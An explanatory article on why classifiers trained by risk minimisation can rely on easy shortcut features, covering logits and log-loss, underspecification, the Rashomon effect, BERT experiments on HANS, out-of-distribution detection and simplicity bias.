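# Why classification training can ignore informative features, and what follows for unfamiliar inputs

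## Classification loss, empirical risk and unfamiliar inputs: the basic ideas

Classification is the machine-learning task of giving an input one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam for an email, or landbird or waterbird for a photograph. A classifier is a function that does this. Developers usually build one by collecting examples with known labels, choosing a family of functions with adjustable numbers, and running an optimisation procedure that changes those numbers until the function fits the examples. Today the function is usually a neural network, and its adjustable numbers are called weights.

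Many different functions can correctly label the same few thousand training photographs but disagree about the next one, particularly if it resembles little in the collection. Researchers who study this problem ask which of these functions training produces, and why it so often produces one that relies on an easy cue and ignores other informative cues.

### Logits, margins and losses

A binary classifier chooses between two labels, which theorists write as +1 and −1. Here +1 means "waterbird" and −1 means "landbird". For an input x, the classifier computes a number f(x), called the logit. A positive logit means "waterbird" and a negative one "landbird", and the further the logit is from zero, the more confident the answer. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns the logit into a probability for the label +1. For example, a logit of 0 becomes 0.5, a logit of 2 becomes 0.88, and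 a logit of −2 becomes 0.12. With more than two classes, the network computes one logit per class, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities that add up to one.

*Distribution of Classification Margins* (Banburski, De La Torre and colleagues, 2021) defines the margin as the true label y times the logit f(x). A landbird (y = −1) with a logit of −3 has a margin of 3, so the answer is right and fairly confident. With a logit of +3, the same bird has a margin of −3, so the answer is wrong. "Margin" can also mean the distance from an input to the boundary where the classifier switches labels. This distance can stay the same when y·f(x) changes. If a linear classifier computes f(x) as a weighted sum of the input's numbers, doubling every weight doubles every y·f(x) but doesn't move the boundary or change any predicted label.

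A loss function puts a price on the classifier's output for one example. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. A margin of exactly 0 needs a convention, and *Optimization Methods for Supervised Machine Learning* (2017), a survey, counts it as an error. The log-loss, or cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. That probability is σ(f(x)) when the label is +1 and 1 − σ(f(x)), which equals σ(−f(x)), when the label is −1. Both cases come to σ(margin), so the log-loss is

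log(1 + exp(−margin)).

| Margin | Probability given to the correct label | 0-1 loss | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 1 | 5.007 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0 | 0.313 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0 | 0.007 |

When the margin increases from 1 to 5, the 0-1 loss stays the same, while the log-loss falls by a factor of about 47. The log-loss never reaches zero at any finite margin. A classifier that already labels every training example correctly can therefore still lower its log-loss by becoming more confident, so training does not stop automatically once the errors are gone.

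Developers usually care about errors, but they do not minimise the 0-1 loss directly, for two reasons given in the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). The problem is NP-hard even for linear classifiers, which means that no efficient general method is known, and methods that follow the slope of the loss fail because the 0-1 loss is flat almost everywhere. The log-loss is a smooth substitute. In some cases theorists can prove that a low value of the substitute implies a low error rate, but according to the textbook, practitioners in general choose such losses by trial and error.

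### Empirical risk, population risk and gradient descent

A loss concerns one example, and a risk is an average of losses. The empirical risk of a classifier f on n training examples is

(1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)].

For a training set of three examples with margins of 0, 1 and 5, the empirical risk is about 0.34 under the log-loss and 1/3 under the 0-1 loss. The population risk is the expected loss on a new example drawn from the same distribution as the training set. Under the 0-1 loss, it equals the probability of misclassifying that example.

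Developers want a low population risk and cannot compute it, because they do not know the distribution. They can always compute the empirical risk. Empirical risk minimisation is the principle of choosing, from the permitted class of functions, one whose empirical risk is as low as possible; any such function is an empirical risk minimiser. (Under the log-loss the phrase needs a little latitude. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, point out that when a linear classifier can label every training example correctly, its loss can come as close to zero as one likes, but no finite weights attain zero.)

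Whether the principle delivers what developers want also depends on the population risk minus the empirical risk, which *Patterns, predictions, and actions* calls the generalisation gap. Guarantees that this gap is small typically assume that training examples and fresh examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, so they do not cover inputs that the distribution would almost never produce. Sen, Mardziel and colleagues (2018) note in *Supervising Feature Influence* that risk minimisation therefore constrains a classifier only on points from the distribution, and gives no reason to prefer one of two classifiers that agree on those points.

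The usual way to lower the empirical risk is gradient descent. The procedure starts from some initial weights and computes the gradient, the list of slopes that gives how fast the risk would rise if each weight grew a little. It then moves all the weights a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient.

The learning rate sets the size of the step. Developers usually estimate the gradient from one example or a small batch at a time, a variant called stochastic gradient descent. An example's contribution to the gradient depends on its margin. The slope of the log-loss at margin m is −σ(−m), where σ(−m) is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label. The size of this slope is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.27 at a margin of 1 and 0.007 at a margin of 5, so an example that the classifier already fits with confidence hardly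 moves the weights.

### Features

A feature is a property of the input, or some function of it, that a classifier can use. In a photograph of a duck on a lake, the shape of the duck's body and the water behind it are both features. Both help to predict the label "waterbird", because ducks are often on water, but only the body determines whether the label is correct.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) turned this case into a benchmark called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) and land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest) from another. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

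A classifier that used only the background would get about 95% of these training images right. One that had learned to recognise the bodies could get all of them right, but so could one that relied mostly on the background and had memorised the few exceptions. The empirical risk depends only on the margins, so it is the same for any two classifiers that reach the same margins, whichever features they use. The artificial images are useful here because the researchers know which features are present and can make them indicate different classes at will, whereas the features in ordinary photographs are seldom so easy to separate.

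### What one may want on an unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that the training distribution would rarely or never produce. Researchers commonly distinguish covariate shift, where the appearance changes but the label is still a known one, from semantic shift, where the input belongs to no known class. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a driving system trained in sunny weather. A car in the snow is a covariate shift for this system, and a deer is a semantic shift if deer were never among the classes. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most work on detection uses "out-of-distribution" only for new classes, though some also includes changes of appearance. A waterbird in a bamboo forest has a familiar label and a rare setting, so it counts as OOD only under the broader definition.

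One goal is for the classifier to give the right label despite the change, which researchers call OOD generalisation. Another is OOD detection, which means signalling that the input is unusual so that a person or another system can take over. The deer requires a signal because no available label is correct. For the car in the snow, the right label is usually more useful than a signal, but *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives a reason to signal such changes too, because a system deployed at night may perform worse even if it meets only familiar categories.

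These aims can conflict. If a network generalises well across weather, its output hardly changes when snow appears, so that output is poor at detecting snow. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) measured a conflict of this kind by comparing an image classifier trained in the ordinary way with one trained using outlier exposure, which adds unrelated images and trains the network to be uncertain about them. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the tests with new classes, but it lowered accuracy on familiar classes with a changed appearance by more than 10%.

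The conflict between detecting unfamiliar objects and correctly labelling distorted versions of familiar ones is probably avoidable. Bai and colleagues began with an existing detection method that separated handwritten digits from pictures of clothing almost perfectly, but labelled only 88.1% of distorted digits correctly, against 97.9% of clean ones. By requiring the network to treat clean digits as familiar by a wider margin, they raised accuracy on the distorted digits to 96.5% without making detection worse. Their method needs unlabelled data that already contains both kinds of input, which a developer can normally gather only after the classifier is in use.

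### Worst-group accuracy and AUROC

Researchers commonly use worst-group accuracy to measure whether a classifier answers correctly when features disagree. They divide the test examples into groups by label and by the feature that might mislead, compute the accuracy within each group, and report the lowest. In Waterbirds, there are four groups: waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on land and landbirds on water. Average accuracy can be high even when the classifier fails on a small group. For example, the background-only classifier would have an average accuracy of about 95% in the training mixture but a worst-group accuracy of zero.

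Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds by empirical risk minimisation, and it reached 100% accuracy on the training images in every group, including the smallest. On test images, its average accuracy, weighted to match the training mixture, was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. Checking the training accuracy of each group separately would not have revealed this shortfall. Later methods improve on these 2019 figures, but worst-group accuracy is still in use. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports it alongside average accuracy. The paper also notes a known fault in Waterbirds, which labels three species of landbird as "waterbird", so some of the recorded mistakes are due to wrong labels.

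Detection needs a different measure, because a detector scores how unusual each input is and someone must choose the threshold for flagging it. A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but raises more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. Here, it is the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, following the interpretation in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). Suppose two familiar inputs score 0.1 and 0.4, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.3 and 0.8. The unfamiliar input scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

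AUROC depends only on ranking, so it can be high even when a classifier is far too confident on unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and the network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. Using low confidence as the score for unusualness still gave an AUROC of 0.90, because most real digits received even higher probabilities. The AUROC was 0.85 with printed characters in place of noise, and 0.96 with handwritten characters from other alphabets. An AUROC therefore depends on both the detector and the particular familiar and unfamiliar collections being compared.

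The choice of datasets can also make a detector look better than it is. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) observes that many methods meant to detect new classes actually respond to changes in appearance. According to the paper, the usual benchmarks don't reveal this because they either leave out familiar classes with a new appearance or count them as unfamiliar.

### The question that a low training loss leaves open

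Sen and colleagues describe a lender whose young applicants have low incomes and whose older applicants have high ones. Three rules, one using only income, one using only age and one adding the two together, make nearly the same decisions about these applicants, and all three have a low risk. The rules would treat a young applicant with a high income differently, but such applicants are too rare in the data to have much effect on the average loss. Low risk alone therefore doesn't determine which of the three rules the training procedure returns.

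Training still returns one solution, and with networks the outcome is far from random. The question is what a low training loss leaves undecided and what decides it. Possible deciding factors are the shape of the loss, the path that gradient descent takes, the architecture of the network and the composition of the data. The answer matters for the rich young applicant, who may get the wrong decision. It also matters for detecting unusual inputs, since a network cannot use a feature to flag an input if that feature leaves no trace in its internal representation.

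## When several classifiers minimise the same risk

The lender's three rules had almost the same risk. Exact ties are also possible. Some exist only because the training set is finite, while others would persist with unlimited data from the same distribution. Under the log-loss, if some choice of weights labels all the data correctly, there may be no best choice. In that case, many different ways of changing the weights bring the loss ever closer to its lower limit without reaching it.

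### What the empirical and population risks determine

If the permitted class contains every possible function, the output of any empirical risk minimiser can change everywhere except at the training inputs without affecting its empirical risk. Practical classes are narrower. A linear rule, for example, cannot take arbitrary values between two training points. But several classifiers still minimise the risk whenever the class has some freedom left after fitting the examples. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) compare this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has a subspace of solutions. They regard this as inherent to models with more parameters than data points.

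Unlimited data would settle much more. Take one input x, let p be the true probability that its label is +1, and let q = σ(f(x)) be the probability that the classifier gives. The expected log-loss at this input is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

If the positive class has true probability p and the classifier predicts q, the slope of the expected log-loss with respect to q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. A classifier that minimises the population log-loss must therefore give the true probability P(y | x), so its logit must be log(p/(1 − p)). To minimise the 0-1 loss, the logit only has to be on the correct side of zero.

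A set of inputs with probability zero contributes nothing to the population risk, so a classifier can give any answers there and still minimise that risk. If two features each reveal the label and always agree, inputs on which they disagree have probability zero, so minimising the population log-loss does not determine the classifier's answers on those inputs.

Sen and colleagues prove a related result for inputs that are rare but not impossible. They measure a feature's influence as the probability that the prediction changes when the feature's value is replaced with a random draw from its overall distribution and the other features stay fixed. Suppose that some region contains at most a fraction ε of the real data, but these replacements move inputs into it from outside with probability γ. Then for any classifier h, there is a classifier that differs from h on at most a fraction ε of the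 data and gives the feature an influence of at least γ/2. There is also one within the same limit that gives it an influence of at most 1 − γ/2. The proof keeps h outside the region and assigns labels inside it by coin flips. The influence averaged over all possible assignments satisfies both bounds, so for each bound at least one assignment satisfies it.

In the simplest case, two features always match the label, which is +1 or −1 equally often. A rule that uses only the first feature makes no errors on the data, and neither does a rule that uses only the second. The first feature has an influence of 0.5 under the first rule, because half of the swaps reverse its sign, and 0 under the second.

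### A data set with two redundant features

The case without a minimiser is easiest to see in a very small data set. Let every input be x = y(3, 1), so that examples with the label +1 sit at (3, 1) and examples with the label −1 sit at (−3, −1). The sign of either feature reveals the label, and the first feature is three times as large as the second. A linear rule computes f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its margin is the same on every example, 3w₁ + w₂, so its empirical risk is

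log(1 + exp(−(3w₁ + w₂))).

Every rule with 3w₁ + w₂ above zero labels all the data correctly. Three such rules give different answers on (−3, 1), where the features disagree:

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Use of the features | Training margin | Log-loss | Logit on (−3, 1) | Answer on (−3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | First only | 3 | 0.049 | −3 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | Second only | 1 | 0.313 | 1 | +1 |
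| (1, −2) | Both, the second backwards | 1 | 0.313 | −5 | −1 |

The rule (1, −2) counts a positive value of the second feature as evidence for −1, although in the data such a value always comes with the label +1. The rule makes no training errors because the first feature's contribution outweighs the second's.

None of these rules minimises the log-loss, because multiplying the weights by ten brings every loss below 0.00005, and larger multiples reduce the losses further. The loss approaches its lower limit of 0 as the weights grow in any direction with 3w₁ + w₂ above zero. Banburski and colleagues note that the overall size of a deep network's weights also diverges during gradient descent on losses of this type, so one can study the convergence of the weights only after normalising their size. The direction gradient descent takes depends on the training procedure, not on the risk alone.

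In the table, (1, 0) has the lowest loss only because of its scale. Tripling the other two rules gives (0, 3) and (3, −6), which also have a margin of 3 and a log-loss of 0.049. On (−3, 1), the three rules now have logits of −3, 3 and −15, so they give the label +1 a probability of 5%, 95% and less than one in a million. In general, adding any multiple of (1, −3) to the weights leaves every training margin unchanged but changes the logit on (−3, 1), so any logit on that input is compatible with any training loss.

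Label noise would give the loss a minimum again, but many classifiers would still reach it. If 5% of the labels at each point were wrong, the population log-loss would be lowest where 3w₁ + w₂ = log(0.95/0.05), about 2.94. The weights that satisfy this equation form a line, and weights on that line can give the input (−3, 1) any logit.

### Redundant, irrelevant and shortcut features

In this data set each feature is redundant given the other, because x₂ adds no information about the label once x₁ is known, and vice versa. Redundancy can also hold in only one direction. In Waterbirds, the bird's body determines the label, so the background is redundant given the body. But the body still adds information once the background is known, because the background doesn't match the label in 5% of the training images.

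An irrelevant feature is independent of the label, both alone and together with the other features, like the result of a coin flip attached to each photograph. The coin lands both ways for every kind of bird, so a classifier that minimises the population log-loss must give a photograph the same output whichever way its coin landed. When redundant features always agree, however, minimisers can differ in which of them they use.

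A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Whether a feature is a shortcut therefore depends on a second distribution and can't be established from the training distribution alone. A duck's bill and webbed feet may be redundant given each other without being shortcuts, since both remain good evidence of a duck in a bamboo forest.

Some shortcuts are not redundant. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. The doctors may have used information missing from the rest of the image, in which case the best classifier for that distribution would have to use the ink. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, meaning that even a unique minimiser is unsuitable for its intended use. When a shortcut is redundant, at least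 one minimiser avoids it, but minimising the risk does not guarantee that training will return that minimiser.

### Different weights, same function

Some minimisers of the risk differ only in their weights and give the same output for every input. For example, if a network's hidden units output positive sums unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, doubling all the weights into a unit and halving all the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged. So does swapping two units in the same layer along with their connections. Only minimisers that compute different functions matter for the question here.

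When large networks reach the same risk, it can be hard to tell whether they compute the same function. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compares copies of Pythia-14M, a small language model, that started from different weights but saw the same text in the same order. The copies' ability to interpret ambiguous words developed very similarly during training, but the layer with the most important components for this task varied between copies. Similar scores on one task do not prove that the copies compute the same function, so they might still disagree on other inputs.

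### The Rashomon effect

The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the term "Rashomon effect" in 2001 for cases in which several models describe the same data equally accurately but imply different explanations, so it is unclear which explanation to prefer (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*). The name refers to Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event.

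Later researchers defined the Rashomon set as every model in a class whose empirical loss lies within a chosen tolerance of the best. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) also gives a version for the population risk, which nobody can compute exactly without knowing the distribution. When the log-loss has no minimiser, measuring the tolerance from the infimum of the loss keeps the set non-empty. For the data set x = y(3, 1) and a tolerance of 0.05, the Rashomon set consists of all weights with 3w₁ + w₂ of at least 2.97. Weights in this half-plane can give the input (−3, 1) any logit.

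### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen examined such near-ties in BERT, an early language model then in wide use. Developers adapted BERT to particular tasks by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on labelled examples. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained copy 100 times, varying only the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

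The task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples from MNLI, the dataset that supplied their training data. On average, two models agreed on 93.1% of the examples.

A second test set, HANS, contains pairs for which crude cues and sentence structure lead to different answers. In MNLI, a hypothesis whose words mostly appear in the premise tends to follow from it. HANS includes pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", which use the same words, but the first does not entail the second. Accuracy on these swaps of subject and object ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%, whereas guessing would give 50%. Accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% across all the pairs in which shared words are misleading in this way.

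Other behaviour hardly varied between models. When the premise was a passive sentence and the hypothesis reversed who did what, no model scored above 4%, so training consistently produced the wrong answer. Even where the runs differed, most tended to follow the word-overlap cue, as the mean of 19% shows. A tie in risk explains why different outcomes are possible, but not why one is more common.

McCoy and colleagues attribute the variation to many local minima of the loss that are equally attractive to the network. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues that supports this account. They grouped the 100 models by whether a path of low loss connects their weights. The groups almost matched the split between models that did relatively well on examples with misleading word overlap and models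 that failed on them. But classifiers can also have equal loss without separate minima. For the data set x = y(3, 1), the weights that achieve any given loss form one unbroken line.

Differences between training runs can also reflect luck with a particular test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tunings of the smaller version of BERT on another task. Their error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points on the underlying distribution. A one-point gap between two runs on a test set may therefore reflect little difference on the underlying distribution. Luck with the test set is far too small an effect to explain a range from 0% to 66%.

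D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger BERT. They pretrained it five times from scratch and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. Accuracy on the standard MNLI test stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%, while HANS scores again varied widely and were almost uncorrelated with MNLI accuracy (0.07). HANS scores also depended on the pretraining seed, which fixes the random choices made in pretraining. The original experiment could not have shown this because all its runs started from one pretrained copy.

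### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline, including its data, model and optimiser, underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar risk on held-out data from the training distribution. They suggest comparing two identically trained copies to distinguish underspecification from a structural failure, where the training distribution itself conflicts with the intended use. The copies should show the same defects if the failure is structural, but may fail differently if the pipeline is underspecified.

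Their simplest example comes from epidemiology. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. A β of 0.3 per day with a D of 10 days gives the same growth rate as a β of 0.7 with a D of 2 days, but the standard model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and about 5% in the second. As with 3w₁ + w₂, the data determine one combination of the parameters, but predictions outside the range of the data depend on another.

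The same effect occurs with real genetic data, where many variants are so strongly correlated that researchers usually keep one representative from each cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure that used different representatives. The predictors performed about equally well on held-out British participants, but their performance varied much more on non-British participants. Performance on the British group only weakly predicted performance on the non-British group (a rank correlation of 0.135).

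For image classification, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, then a standard network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million other images. Copies of the same network differed only in random choices. The next table gives each network's mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, on ordinary images, on images with strong artificial distortions, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

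| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Some distortions increase the spread in accuracy between copies more than tenfold, and accuracy on ordinary images does not reliably predict which copies will do better on distorted ones. But this spread is small compared with the accuracy that all the copies lose. Pixelation lowers the accuracy of every copy of ResNet-50 by more than 50 points on average, while the copies differ from one another by only a few points, so random seeds account for little of the loss.

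Comparing random seeds can also underestimate how much classifiers that minimise the same risk can differ. D'Amour and colleagues describe their method as conservative because it samples only the predictors that small changes to one pipeline produce. A procedure that always chose the same minimiser would show no variation across seeds, even if the data allowed very different minimisers.

### Experiments since 2024

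BERT and ResNet-50 are now old models, but newer experiments have found similar variation. In the cleanest of these, *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis trained small language models to turn statements into questions. The training questions fit two rules equally well: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main clause's auxiliary. The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The first produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", and the second produces the correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

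Qin and colleagues trained models from 50 seeds on each version of the training data. Every model scored 100% on new ambiguous sentences. On sentences where the rules give different answers, stable runs scored either 0% or 100%, and some data mixtures produced both outcomes. Other runs kept switching between the rules during training while their accuracy on ambiguous sentences stayed steady. The two known rules tie exactly in accuracy on ambiguous sentences, whereas the BERT models only had similar scores.

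Evidence from larger models is harder to interpret. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) randomly reset the top layers of Qwen2.5, a family of general language models, and retrained each model with 80 seeds on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. With 10% multiple-choice data, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups, one scoring near 0% on such questions and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model did not split. Seeds can therefore matter a great deal, but the two groups did not have equal risk, because they differed in loss on multiple-choice questions, a kind of example included in the training mixture.

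Larger language models trained from different seeds also become more alike on ordinary text. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of differently seeded models. The larger models diverged and then converged again late in training, but the smaller ones never reconverged. Agreement was weaker on infrequent words, so convergence on typical text is limited evidence that models will agree on unusual inputs.

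Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 small networks, varying one source of randomness at a time. Changing the initial weights often gave fewer near-best models than changing the order of the data, but those models disagreed more about individual inputs. The size of a Rashomon set, the set of near-best models, is therefore a poor measure of how much its members differ. Some models also gave the same answer while apparently relying on different features. This evidence comes from methods that score each feature's importance to a prediction, which do not establish what the network computes.

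The problem also arises with losses other than classification losses. Some methods adapt a trained network to new, unlabelled images by lowering the entropy of its predictions, which makes them more confident. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran one such method on blurred photographs with five seeds. The final entropies were between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy reached only 34.6%.

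### Whether more data removes the problem

More data does not necessarily break these ties. For x = y(3, 1), all three rules in the earlier table remain tied after a million more examples of the same form. Examples such as y(6, 2) do not help either, because they lie along the same line. Held-out data from this distribution cannot show which rule is better for (−3, 1), since that input never occurs in it.

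A single example in which the features disagree is much more informative. If (−3, 1) appears with the label −1, a rule must also satisfy 3w₁ − w₂ > 0. This excludes (0, 1) but keeps (1, 0) and (1, −2), so a rule can still use the second feature backwards. If the label is +1 instead, only (0, 1) remains of the three. Even with such an example, the data may not determine how to classify other inputs. With the label −1, for instance, (1, 0) and (1, 2) both fit all the data but give opposite answers on (−1, 1).

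More data from the same distribution therefore helps only if it includes inputs on which the features disagree, and how fast it helps depends on how common those inputs are. If the features disagree on one input in 10,000, a random sample of 5,000 has a 61% chance of containing no such case. For a sample of 50,000, the chance is below 1%. Even then, a few cases may not be enough, because a flexible network can memorise them, as it could the 56 waterbirds on land.

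The results for BiT are consistent with this account but do not test it directly. BiT was trained on far more images than ResNet-50, yet its copies varied more under altered contrast, though less under pixelation. The comparison does not isolate the effect of data, because BiT was also a bigger network and all its copies shared one pretrained starting point.

Developers can instead create the missing cases. Sen and colleagues repeatedly change one feature of existing examples while keeping the others fixed, ask for the correct labels, and retrain. They prove that if two classifiers disagree on at most a fraction ε₁ of the original data and ε₂ of the altered data, the influence of that feature differs between them by at most ε₁ + ε₂. In their experiments, where a known model supplied the labels, the retrained classifiers used the features much as that model did and kept their accuracy on the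 original data. The method requires someone to label the altered cases, which is easy for a duck on a forest background but harder for an invented loan applicant.

Adding data can also change which rule a model learns, even when the competing rules still fit the training data equally well. Qin and colleagues added a second task in which the model repeated a statement. They left the ambiguous questions unchanged, so both rules still fitted every training question. When none of the repeated statements had a clause between the subject and its verb, all 50 models failed to learn the correct rule for questions. When all the statements had such a clause, the models strongly favoured the correct rule.

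## What makes a feature simple, and how networks are shown to ignore the others

Many researchers attribute preferences such as the BERT models' reliance on word overlap to simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on simple features even when more complex ones predict the label equally well or better. This explanation is circular if "simple" means "whatever networks tend to learn". To test it, researchers need a measure of simplicity they can apply before training and a way to tell which features the trained network uses.

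### Pieces, directions and availability

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest linear pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature alone. A feature that needs fewer pieces is simpler. When the feature is a single number, the pieces are thresholds. One threshold is enough if all positive examples lie above zero and all negative ones below, but four are needed if the classes alternate in five separate bands along the number line. They call a feature with five such bands a 5-slab, and in general a k-slab needs k − 1 thresholds.

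Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, instead ask how many directions in the input space affect a trained network's output. Let P project an input with d numbers onto a subspace of k dimensions, and let P⊥ project it onto everything at right angles to that subspace. Two inputs x and x′ can then form a mixture, Px + P⊥x′. On their definition, a network f has a simplicity bias if

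- k is much smaller than d,
- f(Px + P⊥x′) ≈ f(x) for any two inputs from the data, and
- a separate network trained only on P⊥x reaches high accuracy.

Without the last condition, the definition would also cover networks that ignore only useless directions.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues separate a feature's predictivity from its availability, which earlier work often conflated. They define predictivity as the probability that the feature's sign matches the label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature, and includes anything that makes a network use it more than its statistics would justify. To avoid circularity, they manipulate availability themselves before training, using two methods. Amplification makes the feature's values larger or repeats it across more of the input. Nesting passes the feature through layers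 of a random network, which a classifier has to undo to recover it.

Researchers have defined a simple feature in different ways: as one that varies slowly across the input, one that a small network can learn, one that a linear classifier can read from an untrained network, or one that has a short description. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, reviews these proposals and finds no consensus. He expects the measures to agree closely except on specially constructed functions, but does not test this.

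These measures of simplicity can disagree. In the data set x = y(3, 1), each feature needs one threshold, so the number of pieces is the same, but the first feature is three times as large and therefore more available. Counting pieces and counting directions can even give opposite rankings. Compare a 7-slab with a feature that gives the label +1 when two coordinates have the same sign, where each coordinate lies between 0.1 and 1 in absolute value. The 7-slab is simpler by the number of directions, since it uses one and the same-sign feature uses two. But the same-sign feature is simpler by the number of pieces, since two straight lines are enough to separate its classes, while the 7-slab needs six thresholds.

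### The shuffling test

To find out which features a trained network uses, Shah and colleagues shuffle one feature across the test examples and leave the labels and the other features in place. If the two classes are equally common, the new value points to the wrong label about half the time. Sen and colleagues' influence measure relies on the same kind of replacement but counts only changed predictions, whereas Shah and colleagues compare the accuracy, the AUC and the distribution of the logits before and after shuffling. (Their AUC is the area under the precision-recall curve, not the AUROC, but with equally common classes it takes the same values for perfect and random rankings.)

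The logits are necessary because a network's output can depend on a feature even when its accuracy does not. Suppose two features both equal the label (±1), and a classifier computes f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂, so that every margin is 4. Shuffling x₂ reduces about half the margins to 2, but accuracy and AUC remain perfect, so the classifier's use of x₂ is visible only in the logits. Shuffling x₁ changes about half the margins to −2, and accuracy falls to about 50%.

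Shah and colleagues conclude that a network relies exclusively on a set of features S if two conditions hold. Shuffling S must reduce accuracy and AUC to 0.5 and scatter the logits at random between the classes, and shuffling all the other features must leave all three measures essentially unchanged. Because the test measures only the output, a network could still represent a feature in its inner layers without that feature affecting the logits.

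### One simple feature against 249 complex ones

Shah and colleagues first applied the test to artificial data with 50 features. One feature was linear, with values between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative ones. The other 49 were 5-slabs, independent of one another within each class. Any one of the 50 was enough to label every example correctly. The researchers rotated the data at random so that the features did not line up with individual input numbers.

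They trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and all of them relied on the linear feature alone. Shuffling it reduced the AUC to 0.5. Shuffling all 49 slabs together left the AUC at 1.0, and in the fully connected networks whose logits they plotted, the logits hardly changed, so those networks were about as confident as before. In about half of the shuffled examples, the 49 slabs indicated one label and the linear feature indicated the other, and the networks still predicted the label indicated by the linear feature.

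The networks could learn the slabs. When trained on the same number of examples without the linear feature, they used the slabs and reached 100% accuracy. Adding more slabs to the original data did not make the networks use them. With one linear feature and 249 slabs, networks with 2,000 hidden units still had an AUC of 1.0 after the slabs were shuffled and 0.5 after the linear feature was shuffled.

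Networks trained on another data set, with one 5-slab and 49 7-slabs, relied only on the 5-slab. Each of these features uses a single direction, so the number of directions cannot explain this result, but the number of pieces correctly predicts it.

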